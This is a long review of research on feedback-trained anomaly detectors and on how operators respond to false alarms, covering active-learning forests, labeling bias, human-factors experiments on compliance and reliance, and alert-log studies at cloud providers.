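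*Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) describes a security detector that monitors data volume, the number of addresses contacted and logins outside office hours. When staff start working from home, late logins stop being suspicious. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose server X scores 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on the three measures, and server Y scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. With equal weights of one-third, X totals 0.50 and Y 0.47, so the analyst sees X first and marks it "nominal". If the detector responds by changing the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, X drops to 0.40 and Y rises to 0.54, which puts Y at the top. Every other server flagged mainly for late logins moves down too. A single mark can therefore improve the ranking of alerts nobody has opened, or worsen it if the mark was wrong.

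In active learning, a person usually labels the examples the model is least certain about. When anomalies are rare, most of those examples would turn out to be normal, as *Active Learning-based Isolation Forest (ALIF)* (2022) notes. Labeling the item the model ranks as most anomalous finds more anomalies. *Active Anomaly Detection via Ensembles* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2018) argues that it also trains the model efficiently, because the top-ranked items lie near the boundary the model is learning.

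Their 2018 tests used ten public datasets, from mammography to weather records, and treated one or more rare classes as anomalies. The datasets had between 1,191 and 286,048 items, of which 0.9% to 7% were anomalies. A simulated analyst answered up to 300 questions per dataset, and the researchers averaged ten runs. The forest found significantly more anomalies with feedback than without it. In a streaming version, data arrived in windows of 1,024 or 4,096 items, and the analyst answered 20 questions per window. The results were competitive with those from having all the data at once.

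These results showed that a few hundred labels can improve an anomaly ranking, but under easier conditions than those in cloud operations. Even the rarest anomalies were more than a thousand times as common as the faults in the 1,000-series example. In the smallest dataset, 300 questions covered a quarter of all items. The simulated analyst also answered every question correctly.

### More anomalies, but the same kinds

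The method is still in use in astronomy, where telescopes produce far more alerts than people can examine. *SNAD* (2026) describes software that offers the method alongside a newer variant called PineForest. In *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026), experts give their verdicts through a public bot on the messaging service Telegram, and the model retrains periodically. The researchers had to illustrate the effect of feedback with eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that pass in front of each other, because no other class had both enough reactions and a consistent verdict from all the experts.

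In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) also tested whether feedback helps a detector find new kinds of anomaly. They used accounting records, including a synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries with 850 anomalies of eight types. Their detector was a neural network instead of a forest, but they again requested labels for the entries it ranked most anomalous, in four rounds of 25. The table gives averages over three runs.

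| Method | Anomalies in 100 reviews | Types found, of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking, no feedback | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Retraining without the labels | 40.3 | 3.3 |
| Retraining with the labels | 68.3 | 3.0 |

The control without labels is important because retraining alone can change a ranking. Here, retraining without labels didn't change the average number of anomalies found, so the labels account for the gain. But the labels didn't increase the variety of anomalies found. In each run, a single type made up 79% to 91% of the anomalies found with labels, and four of the eight types never reached the reviewer. A cloud detector that learned the same way might get better at finding full disks while still ranking network faults too low for anyone to see them.

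Feedback also sometimes helped less than choosing a different detector. On four real companies' ledgers with planted anomalies, the feedback method found 17 to 49 more anomalies per 100 reviews than its own starting model. On two of the four, a different detector without feedback found more than the feedback method did. A team couldn't easily have picked that detector in advance, since identifying it required the labels.

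Das and colleagues warned in 2017 that setting one of their parameters too high makes the method concentrate on regions where it has already found anomalies. In 2018 they addressed this by showing the analyst three dissimilar items from the top ten. On most datasets this covered more classes than showing the top three, and on representative datasets it found about as many anomalies as asking about only the top item each time.

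### When busy people mark selectively

In all of these tests, every question got an answer. But on-call engineers choose which alerts to mark, and they may be least likely to mark the serious ones because they are busy fixing them. Suppose that 100 alerts include 5 serious faults, 25 harmless anomalies and 70 false alerts, and that engineers mark 80% of the harmless and false ones but only 20% of the serious ones.

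| | Alerts | Marked | Share of alerts | Share of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 5 | 1 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Harmless | 25 | 20 | 25% | 26% |
| False | 70 | 56 | 70% | 73% |

A model trained on the 77 marked alerts would estimate that 1.3% of alerts are serious, when the true figure is 5%. This error can change which alerts get sent. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alert, an alert is worth sending when its probability of being serious is above 1/31, or 3.2%. The true rate is above that threshold and the model's estimate is below it, so the model would hold back alerts that are worth sending.

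Treating every unmarked alert as serious produces the opposite error. The 23 unmarked alerts consist of 4 serious faults, 5 harmless anomalies and 14 false alerts. With the one serious alert that someone marked, the count of serious alerts would be 24 instead of 5.

If the team knew how often operators mark each kind of alert, it could correct the counts by dividing them by those rates, which gives 1/0.2 = 5 serious, 20/0.8 = 25 harmless and 56/0.8 = 70 false alerts. But the estimate for serious alerts would be based on a single mark. If operators mark each of the five serious alerts independently with a probability of 20%, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that they mark none, and then no correction can recover the missing alerts.

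To learn the marking rates, the team needs people to judge every alert in some batches, including alerts they were too busy to mark at the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment, recommends keeping such a monitoring set separate from the examples used for feedback and training. The monitoring set should have the same share of rare events as real operation. The training examples can contain a larger share, which helps when missed events are the main concern.

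### Why "false" and "harmless" need separate answers

If the only button is labeled "false", an engineer will probably also press it for a real anomaly that needed no action. In the example, the 20 marks on harmless anomalies would then count as "false" along with the 56 on false alerts, and the detector would learn to ignore both kinds of alert.

Suppose a service's memory use climbs abnormally 20 times in a year. A scheduled restart clears the memory in time in 18 cases, and the service crashes first in the other two. The climb looks the same each time, and an engineer marks the 18 harmless cases as false. A detector retrained on these marks learns that climbing memory is normal, so it also stops giving early warning of crashes like those two. If engineers can mark alerts as "real but harmless" instead, the detector can keep flagging the climb while a filter learns from the restart schedule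 which cases can wait.

IBM's four answers keep the two apart, as does the system at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. *A Dataset of Performance Measurements and Alerts from Mozilla (Data Artifact)* (2025) describes how staff who check alerts about slower software mark noise as "invalid" and real changes they decide to leave alone as "wontfix". The dataset counts "wontfix" alerts as true. It puts alerts that are unexamined or still under investigation in a third group instead of assuming they are false.

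### Disagreement, late labels and changing systems

Whether an anomaly is harmless can depend on who receives the alert. Müller describes a grocery chain that monitors its refrigerators. A very brief jump in temperature is physically implausible, so the food team can ignore it, but the maintenance team should replace the sensor. If one model is trained on both teams' marks, either team's marks can suppress alerts the other team needs. The Fink researchers found that astronomers also disagree about what counts as an anomaly, and plan separate models for individual experts.

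Even people with the same job may disagree. In *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity*, Chung, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ten analysts at a financial company to judge whether outgoing emails might be leaking data. Each analyst labelled 20 emails a day for eight working days, without seeing the message text. Five of them trained a shared model, which counted an email as suspicious if at least two of them did. Agreement among the five was low and tended to fall over time, perhaps because they never discussed their decisions. The shared model scored 0.72 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while three models that each learned from one person scored 0.73 to 0.81. Four models are too few to show that groups train worse detectors, but the extra labels did not visibly improve the shared model.

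The analysts also rated their confidence in each label. All six models in the study scored higher with these ratings than with yes-or-no labels, but the researchers thought this was probably because the classes were more evenly balanced in the evaluation. An "unsure" option would still keep a guess from counting as much as a confident label.

A label can also be wrong because it came too early. A detector that gives 20 minutes' warning may send its alert while the service still looks healthy, and an engineer who checks immediately may mark the alert false. Alamir and Dion describe the same problem in factories, where operators record a fault only once they notice its effects, so an early detection counts as a false positive. A cloud team could treat labels as provisional for a few hours and revise them if an incident follows. The wait can be much longer elsewhere. In *A Data-Driven Framework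 for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a study at Ford, a vehicle transmission counts as healthy only after a year without a warranty claim.

However, the system may have changed by the time the label is reliable. Momeni and colleagues reduce the weight of each verdict steadily to zero over 180 days. This removes outdated labels, but it would also erase what a shop's detector had learned from one December sale before the next. Das and colleagues instead compare how new and old data spread across the compartments of each tree in the forest. If at least 10 of the 100 trees show a significant difference, they rebuild those trees. The rebuilt trees lose their learned weights, including any that were still valid.

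### Labels from tickets and incident records

Tickets and incident records can supply labels without asking engineers to press another button. They also include faults missing from the marks, since a serious fault usually leaves a record even if nobody marked its alert, and users may report a fault that raised no alert. In the 100-alert example, matching incidents to alerts could recover the four unmarked serious faults. Then 5 of the 81 labeled alerts would be serious, or 6%, much closer to the true 5%.

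Navarro and Rossi (2021), in *HURRA! Human readable router anomaly detection*, tested labels from solved tickets at 28 internet providers. The median case had 73 measurements, and the engineer who solved it had noted which ones pointed to the problem. For each measurement, the software calculated *K*⁺, the share of past cases in which an engineer flagged it, and *K*⁻, the share in which the engineer passed over it despite a high anomaly score. It then changed the measurement's anomaly score *s* to

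*s* × (1 + *γ*⁺*K*⁺ − *γ*⁻*K*⁻)

where *γ*⁺ and *γ*⁻ set how much past cases count. The researchers tested each case using only what the software had learned from the others. When they combined the ticket history with an idealised choice of the better of two detectors for each case, agreement with the engineers' rankings rose by 4%, and engineers would have had about two fewer measurements to read per case. The gain was small, but there was little to learn from, since any two cases had fewer than 5% of their measurements in common.

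Learning from the measurements engineers had flagged was more reliable than learning from those they had passed over. Giving the passed-over measurements heavy weight made the rankings worse. Navarro and Rossi recommend using only the flagged measurements. A measurement left out of a ticket isn't necessarily normal, because an engineer may omit a real anomaly that is a symptom of another problem. In one case, a routing loop made a router discard many packets, and the engineer flagged only the loop.

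Incident records are also scarce. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends collecting labels from operational logs, such as records of automatic shutdowns, but the archives it cites contain only 12 to 21 failures each. The labels can be wrong too. At Google, analysts sometimes escalated a ticket for reasons unrelated to the command that triggered it, or closed one as false because of a separate issue.

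Software that labels alerts by matching them to incidents will mark a successful early warning as false if no incident follows. This can happen when an alert prompts an engineer to clear a disk before it fills up. A record of the engineer's actions could correct the label. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a related check in hospitals, where software extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with a model's predictions. When the two conflict, staff can inspect the case, since either may be wrong. A cloud team could similarly review an alert when an engineer's mark conflicts with the incident record.

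## Controlled experiments on people who work with unreliable alarms

An engineer's response to an alert depends partly on the alerts that came before it. Researchers can isolate this effect in the laboratory by giving several groups the same task and varying how often each group's alarms are wrong.

### Compliance and reliance

Much of this research builds on a distinction by Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds. Reliance means trusting that all is well while the alarm is silent. As Wiczorek and colleagues explain Meyer's account, compliance should depend only on the alarm's precision. Reliance should depend only on how often silence is right, a share that statisticians call the negative predictive value:

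P(no fault | silence) = correct silences / (correct silences + missed faults)

Only 0.6% of the alerts from the detector that watches 1,000 series are real. The detector raises no alert in about 287,710 tests a day and misses an average of 0.2 faults, so its silence is right more than 99.9999% of the time, mainly because faults are so rare. On Meyer's account, an engineer should doubt almost every alert from this detector but has little reason to keep checking the graphs between alerts. More false alerts should reduce compliance and leave reliance unchanged.

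### How false alarms affect trust in silence

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. In half of the 80 scored 30-second trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group worked without an aid. The other three heard voice alerts from an aid, which was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the third.

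The researchers scored detection with *d′*, a measure of how well someone tells faults from non-faults:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of faults the person reports, *F* is the share of fault-free trials in which the person reports a fault, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0, while reporting 90% of faults and reporting a fault in 10% of fault-free trials gives about 2.6.

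| Aid | Alarms that were real | Silences that were right | Seconds to respond to a real alarm | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long to respond to a real alarm as those with the perfect aid, and they detected faults less well than students with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the real alarms but only 35% of the false ones, so they were probably checking the gauge before they answered. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid often missed faults responded to its few alarms as fast as anyone else, and by watching the gauge themselves they caught 95% of the faults it missed.

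The results for reliance contradicted the prediction. Before any alarm or fault, students with the false-alarm-prone aid had an average tracking error of 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and no more than 131 in the other two groups. The difference from the perfect aid was too large to attribute to chance, but the difference from the miss-prone aid could be chance. False alarms had apparently drawn students' attention to the gauge even when the aid was silent, although they could have ignored the gauge at those times because the aid never missed a fault.

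Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so damage trust in the whole system. They also suggest that students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. This aid sounded in nine trials out of ten, always within the first 12 seconds, so even a student who completely trusted its silence would have had good reason to look early.

Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students search blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). The students learned after every image whether they had been right. In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time. Students relied on it in the group whose red cue was right 95% of the time, but not at all in the group whose red cue was right 75% of the time. In the other two groups, making the green cue more accurate had no effect on compliance with the red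 one.

These students saw a cue and a result every time, so false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. That counts against the simplest version of the first explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them check more. False alerts take cloud engineers time to dismiss, and if the engineers react as the students did, they may also go back to watching dashboards, which the detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

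Wickens and Colcombe reported a different result in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Student pilots tracked a target while monitoring a display of nearby aircraft. One group of 12 had an alert with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another group of 12 had an alert with four false alarms for every miss. The second group had higher sensitivity (*d′* of 3.38 against 1.89) and lower tracking error (245 against 274), although some of its responses to alerts were slower.

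The two experiments contradict each other less than they appear to, because their aids differed in precision. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, lowering the threshold reduced misses from ten to four per 80 aircraft, while precision fell only from 78% to about 70%. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid had a precision of 56% and no advantage in detection over the perfect aid. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement they found, and they warned against expecting it from systems in which most alerts are false.

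### Where the 70% figure comes from

According to an often-quoted rule, an alarm must be right about 70% of the time to help. The rule comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, except for a few scores of 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

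Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, checked this figure for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The synthesis describes its data as coming from 20 studies, while Rein and colleagues count 16. They rejected several that had no proper comparison without an aid, added three others, and ended up with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Their line was

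effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 0.65. The confidence interval was much wider, from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in effect size.

Even that estimate depends heavily on one research group. All nine comparisons in which the aid made performance worse came from two studies with similar simulated flying tasks, and one of those was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. In the other ten studies, no aid made performance worse on average, so they can't be used to estimate a crossover point.

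The larger difficulty for cloud teams is that reliability here means accuracy, which counts every correct silence (no alert when nothing is wrong) as a success. The detector in the 1,000-series example therefore passes the 70% test with 99.9%, but its reliability would fall to 0.6% if correct silences were left out. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that warns air traffic controllers of converging aircraft. The software exceeded their 65% threshold if they counted every correct silence and fell short if they counted none.

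Precision would be a more useful measure for an alert queue, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between precision and how much an aid helped. In one of their studies, students searched much better with an aid whose alerts were right only 23% of the time. A cloud team therefore can't use the 70% figure as a minimum precision.

### Responding as often as the alarm is right

When people can't easily check an alarm, they often respond to about the share of alarms they believe are real. Psychologists call this probability matching. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, summarise several experiments in which researchers told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and people responded to roughly that share of alarms.

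Matching sounds reasonable but leads to more errors than a consistent policy. Suppose an alarm is right 75% of the time and both kinds of error cost the same. Someone who responds to every alarm makes the right decision 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of the time. The loss is greater when a missed fault costs more than a false alert. In the 1,000-series example, an engineer who matched a precision of 0.6% would respond to about one real fault every three months, while about 1.8 real alerts arrived every day.

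However, matching is less of a problem when people can check an alarm, as engineers usually can by opening a graph. In the experiments that Layman and Roden summarise, people who knew that an alarm was unreliable checked it more often, which made them slower. People with too little information to check tended to respond to all alarms or none. An average response rate of 50% could therefore come from a group in which half the people respond to every alarm and the other half to none.

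### Sorting intrusion alerts

Layman and Roden's own experiment is closer to operations work. Their 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university, played junior security analysts. Each alert showed that one user had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. The volunteers saw the number of failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had disguised their location with a virtual private network. Using a written guide to weighing these clues, they decided whether to escalate the alert to a senior analyst.

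Both groups judged 50 scored alerts, of which 25 were real for one group and seven for the other. The volunteers did not know how reliable the system was and received no feedback during the main task.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
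| Minutes taken (median) | 13.4 | 18.8 |

Layman and Roden conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate, but much of the drop from 80% to 33% would occur even if analysts judged alerts equally well. The averages for the first group imply that its members escalated about 78% of real alerts and 28% of false ones. Someone who escalated at the same rates when given seven real and 43 false alerts would escalate about five real and 12 false ones, so only 31% of the escalations would be real. The two groups also made almost the same share of correct decisions overall, which suggests that the extra false alarms did not make people much worse at judging alerts.

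The difference in time is harder to explain this way. The second group took 40% longer to review the same number of alerts, perhaps because false alerts take longer to judge or because its members had seen too few real alerts to recognise them quickly.

The experiment also can't rule out a moderate rise in missed attacks. With only seven real alerts, each miss lowered a person's detection rate by 14 percentage points. The mean rate was lower in the second group (69% against 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Layman and Roden contrast their result with an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock on malicious emails, in which detection suffered only when 99% of the emails were harmless. In a cloud queue, 99% or more of the alerts could be false.

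Because both groups handled 50 alerts, the experiment tested the effect of precision at a constant volume. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes an experiment that varied the volume of irrelevant alerts instead. In it, 124 master's students worked in 63 small groups on a university's real security-monitoring system. For about half of the groups, the researchers switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules (14%). The disabled rules reported activity such as the use of chat software, which the university did not forbid.

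The researchers then inserted two attacks into recorded network traffic, one that set off many alerts and one that set off a single high-priority alert. The reduced rule set kept all of these alerts. With it, about as many groups found the first attack, but the odds of finding the second were about three times as high. Irrelevant alerts therefore seem to do the most harm when a real problem sets off only one alert.

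The size of this effect is uncertain. Groups with fewer rules submitted more reports, 89 compared with 73, and reporting a harmless event carried no penalty, so some of their advantage may have come from reporting more of what they saw. All the students also knew there would be at least one attack during the 50 minutes, which gave them a reason to keep searching that an analyst doesn't have on an ordinary day.

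### Warnings that drivers ignored

In Song and Wolfe (2026), *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, licensed drivers watched short dashcam videos and pressed a key when they saw a hazard. They made no more use of a warning that was right 80% of the time than of one that was right 50% of the time, which suggests that they did not match their responses to the alarm's precision.

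In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and a beep signaled 80% of them. The beep helped drivers detect hazards faster, even when it came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, half of the videos contained no hazard. Of the beeps, 80% were real for one group and 50% for the other. The beeps did not help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately.

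Earlier driving studies are also hard to reconcile with matching. Song and Wolfe cite two in which compliance stayed similar at different false-alarm rates, and a third in which false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the warnings were less affected when the system missed a hazard. These studies had at most eight false alarms per session, whereas everyone in the second dashcam experiment heard at least 20. Song and Wolfe therefore suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms before they stop using a warning, whatever the rate. If so, a cloud team might halve its false alerts and see no change in behaviour because the number was still above that limit.

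However, nobody has tested this idea by varying the number and the rate separately. The drivers in the second experiment may also have had little use for the beep, because they already located about 93% of the hazards correctly.

Song and Wolfe discuss another possible reason for the difference, which is that drivers seem to mind an alarm less if they can see why it sounded, for instance because a car ahead braked and then moved on. Researchers call such alarms unnecessary instead of false, and several driving studies found that they reduce compliance less than false alarms do. In cloud operations, the nearest equivalent is an alert about a real but harmless anomaly. An engineer who can see that a planned restart caused the alert may keep more trust in the detector than one who finds nothing on the graph.

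### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Engineers may ignore a good detector because they trust their own judgement more. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this explanation with 80 students, who sorted faulty products from sound ones by the length of bars on a screen. The students first worked alone, then with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Half of them learned after each decision whether they had been right.

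The researchers reported *d′*. The table converts it to percentages of correct decisions, assuming that the students had no preference for either answer.

| | Aid alone | Student with aid, no feedback | Student with aid and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good aid | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| Poor aid | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Working alone, the students were right about 81% of the time. With the good aid and no feedback, they did not improve significantly, even though they could have reached 90% by copying all its answers. With the poor aid, they did significantly worse than on their own. They over-trusted it in the practical sense that they followed advice they would have done better to ignore, even though they had rated their trust in the aid well below their confidence in themselves.

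Self-confidence did not predict how much the students used either aid. Trust after training weakly predicted their reliance on "pass" cues, but not their compliance with "sort out" cues. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, giving its advice some weight out of cooperation even when the advice is poor, and wanting to contribute something themselves even when the aid is better.

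Feedback helped only with the good aid. Participants received feedback after every decision, which rarely happens on call, where an engineer who dismisses an alert may never learn whether anything was wrong. The results with the poor aid suggest that if a team adds automated verdicts to its alerts and they are worse than the engineers' own judgement, telling engineers to treat them with caution may not prevent harm.

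### Telling people how accurate or certain an alarm is

Telling people how good the aid is, a natural remedy for both problems, can make their decisions worse, as Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) found in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*. They tested 645 people online with 200 breast X-ray images, 12 of which contained a cancer. In six of the seven groups, software drew red boxes around suspicious areas. Depending on the group, it marked the cancer in 33%, 67% or 83% of the images that had one, and the researchers told half of these groups the percentage.

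The groups that knew the percentage did not miss fewer cancers than the uninformed groups. They raised more false alarms with the 33% and 67% aids, but not with the 83% aid, and their overall *d′* was slightly lower. They did not raise significantly more false alarms than a group with no aid, so knowing the percentage seems to have removed a benefit that some uninformed groups got from the boxes.

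Kunar and colleagues discuss overtrust and underuse as explanations but did not measure what people thought of the aid. The wording of the instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told people that the box would "highlight the cancer 83% of the time", which is the aid's recall. But it also drew boxes on 47 healthy images, so only 10 of its 58 boxes, or 17%, marked a cancer. Anyone who took 83% as the chance that a box was right would have overestimated that chance almost fivefold. A cloud team that shows a detector's recall on its alerts risks the same misunderstanding.

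An overall percentage doesn't help people decide which alerts to believe, so some researchers have tried alarms that report a level of certainty each time. In half of their sessions, Wickens and Colcombe replaced the plain alert with one that also had a "maybe" level for close cases. They expected pilots to switch tasks only for serious warnings, but found no general benefit. The extra level made tracking slightly worse in their first experiment, and in both experiments it caused problems in some conditions when tracking was difficult. They cite older experiments with more favourable results. In one, graded alarms improved detection when the other task was hard, and in another they made a visual search more accurate.

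*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an aid that gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. The aid was good (*d′* = 3), but people using it performed close to the least efficient model the researchers compared them with. Pairs of people combined their judgements far more efficiently than a person and the aid did. Showing the aid's certainty was evidently not enough to make people use its advice well.

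None of these displays gave a reason for a particular alarm. Unlike a score of 80%, a reason such as "failed requests doubled straight after a release" is something an engineer can check. The poor results for accuracy and certainty displays are therefore not evidence against giving such reasons.

### How a session differs from months on call

Real problems are much more common in laboratories than in cloud operations, since researchers need enough of them to measure performance within a session.

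| Setting | People | Alerts that are real | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false-alarm-prone aid | Students | 56% | 80 trials, 40 minutes |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | Students | 70% or 90% | About an hour |
| Layman and Roden | Mostly students | 14% or 50% | Under an hour |
| Song and Wolfe, second experiment | Young drivers | 50% or 80% | 400 videos |
| Kunar and colleagues | Online volunteers | 7% to 17% | 200 images |
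| 1,000-series example | On-call engineers | 0.6% | 290 alerts a day |

People who search X-ray images or luggage miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and Song and Wolfe cite the same effect in driving. Experiments in which half of the trials contain a fault may therefore overestimate the share of faults that engineers would catch. But engineers know their own services, and experience of a particular network helped people judge intrusion alerts in an experiment that Layman and Roden cite, so results from students could underestimate how well engineers would do.

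The incentives also differ. In both experiments by Wiczorek and Meyer's group, participants lost ten points towards a lottery for each missed target and each false alarm. For an engineer, a miss usually does far more harm than a false alert, but checking a doubtful alert also interrupts other work or sleep.

Participants in these experiments also couldn't mute the alarm, change its threshold or ask another team to fix it, all of which engineers say they do. They could only choose whether and when to respond. A team that muted an alarm after the fiftieth false alert would stop responding to it altogether, while a team that repaired the threshold might start responding again. An hour-long session in which participants can't change the alarm doesn't show which of these a team would choose.

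## Alert logs from clouds, hospitals and process plants

Alert logs cover months or years of real alerts. A typical log records when each alert fired, which rule triggered it and when it cleared. Some logs also record what the responder did. Researchers have used cloud logs mostly to count alerts and find badly designed rules, and hospital logs to measure how people respond.

### Six faulty patterns at Huawei Cloud

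Yang and colleagues analysed more than 4 million alerts that Huawei Cloud produced over two years. The alerts came from 2,010 rules, so the average rule fired almost 2,000 times, or between two and three times a day.

The researchers looked for badly designed rules among the 30% whose alerts had taken engineers longest to process. They looked for harmful floods in every hour when one region of the cloud sent more than 200 alerts, a limit that experienced engineers confirmed is the most a team can handle. They also searched incident reports for complaints about alerts. Experienced engineers then decided which candidates were real defects, which left six patterns. The researchers asked 18 on-call engineers, ten of them with more than three years' experience, how much each pattern hinders diagnosis.

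| Pattern | Example | Engineers' ratings (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear name or description | An alert titled "Instance x is abnormal" | All see an effect, 11 a high one |
| Misleading severity | A fault still ranked as urgent after an upgrade has made it harmless | 16 see an effect |
| Improper or outdated rule | An alert about one machine's processor use, which customers may never notice | 13 see a high effect |
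| Transient and toggling alerts | An alert that keeps opening and clearing itself as a measurement hovers around its limit | 17 see an effect |
| Repeating alerts | The same low-level warning, hour after hour | 17 see an effect |
| Cascading alerts | A full disk in the storage service, then failed writes in the database | All see an effect |

A simplified case from the study shows why cascading alerts are hard to read. At 06:36 the storage service reported a full disk. Two minutes later the database, which keeps its data there, sent two alerts that it could not save changes. An engineer who knows about this dependency recognizes that all three alerts come from one problem, but a newcomer sees three separate problems. The disk alert was ranked "major" and the database alerts "critical", so anyone working through the list by severity would have looked at the database failures before the full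 disk that caused them.

Repeating and cascading alerts cause most of their harm during alert storms, which Yang and colleagues define as more than 100 alerts from a region in an hour. By that definition, storms occur weekly or even daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers said storms greatly fatigued them. In an earlier study of storms at a large commercial bank, Zhao and colleagues used the term more strictly, to mean something like hundreds of alerts from different services within a minute.

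One alert storm at Huawei lasted from seven in the morning until noon and produced 2,751 alerts from 200 rules. About 30% of each hour's alerts were the same lowest-severity warning about the number of processes in HAProxy, a program that distributes requests among servers. Removing that warning would still have left about 385 alerts an hour, nearly twice what a team can handle.

Only four of the 18 engineers found the written standard procedures for handling alerts helpful, and all ten of the most experienced engineers said the procedures were of limited help.

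The ratings measure what engineers find difficult, but not how many of the 4 million alerts fit each pattern or how many faults people missed because of them. The selection method may also have excluded alerts that engineers have learned to disregard, since an alert they dismiss in two seconds is unlikely to be among the slowest 30%.

### Two hundred alerts a minute

Alert volumes were far higher at the internet company that Yu and colleagues call Company-X than at Huawei, whose teams were at their limit with 200 alerts an hour. Yu and colleagues collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 Company-X systems with 200,000 rules in total. Over 70% of the systems each averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day.

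Part of the difference is probably due to what counts as an alert. At Company-X, one rule sends a separate alert for every component that meets its condition, so a rule about processor use could send 500 alerts about 500 components. Engineers had also written overlapping rules, including two in the paper that check whether the same kind of component is running and send separate alerts. Nobody can read 200 alerts a minute, so the count measures the software's output more than what people see.

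When the researchers compared the alerts with incident records, they found systems that sent tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure. They divide this noise into persistent and periodic. Persistent noise continues whether or not the system is working, typically because someone set a threshold inside the normal range, such as a processor limit of 40%. Periodic noise returns on a schedule, such as the surge of alerts from nightly restarts. Because of this finding, they built AlertGuardian to filter both kinds.

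Engineers can hardly have prevented enough failures to explain tens of thousands of alerts a day. But an engineer may have prevented a failure by acting on an alert, so a day without failures doesn't prove that every alert was useless.

### Incidents that no monitor caught

Alert counts leave out faults that raised no alert. Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, studied such faults at Microsoft, using a year of incident records from more than 300 services. Monitors (Microsoft's name for its automatic checks) raised 96.7% of the incidents. Incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors raised, and 3.75 times as long to bring under control.

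The 96.7% makes detection look better than it was. A monitor's alert opens an incident even if nobody investigates it, so false alerts raise the monitors' share. If monitors raised 967 of 1,000 incidents and then sent another 1,000 false alerts, their share would rise to 98% even though they had caught no more faults.

To find out why monitors miss faults, Ganatra and colleagues classified 579 repair tasks that teams had completed after serious incidents. In 40% of them, the data existed but nobody had set up a monitor to use it. In another 18%, the necessary measurement was missing. Faulty alerting logic accounted for 13%, and only about a fifth of those repairs, or roughly 2% of all the tasks, changed a threshold. Badly set thresholds were therefore a minor cause of missed incidents at Microsoft compared with missing monitors. But faulty logic led to an outage more often, in 41% of cases,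 compared with 26% when there was no monitor.

In many of the outages, a monitor had sent an earlier, lower-severity alert. The engineer did not act because the alert did not include the reason it had fired and there was no guide to handling it.

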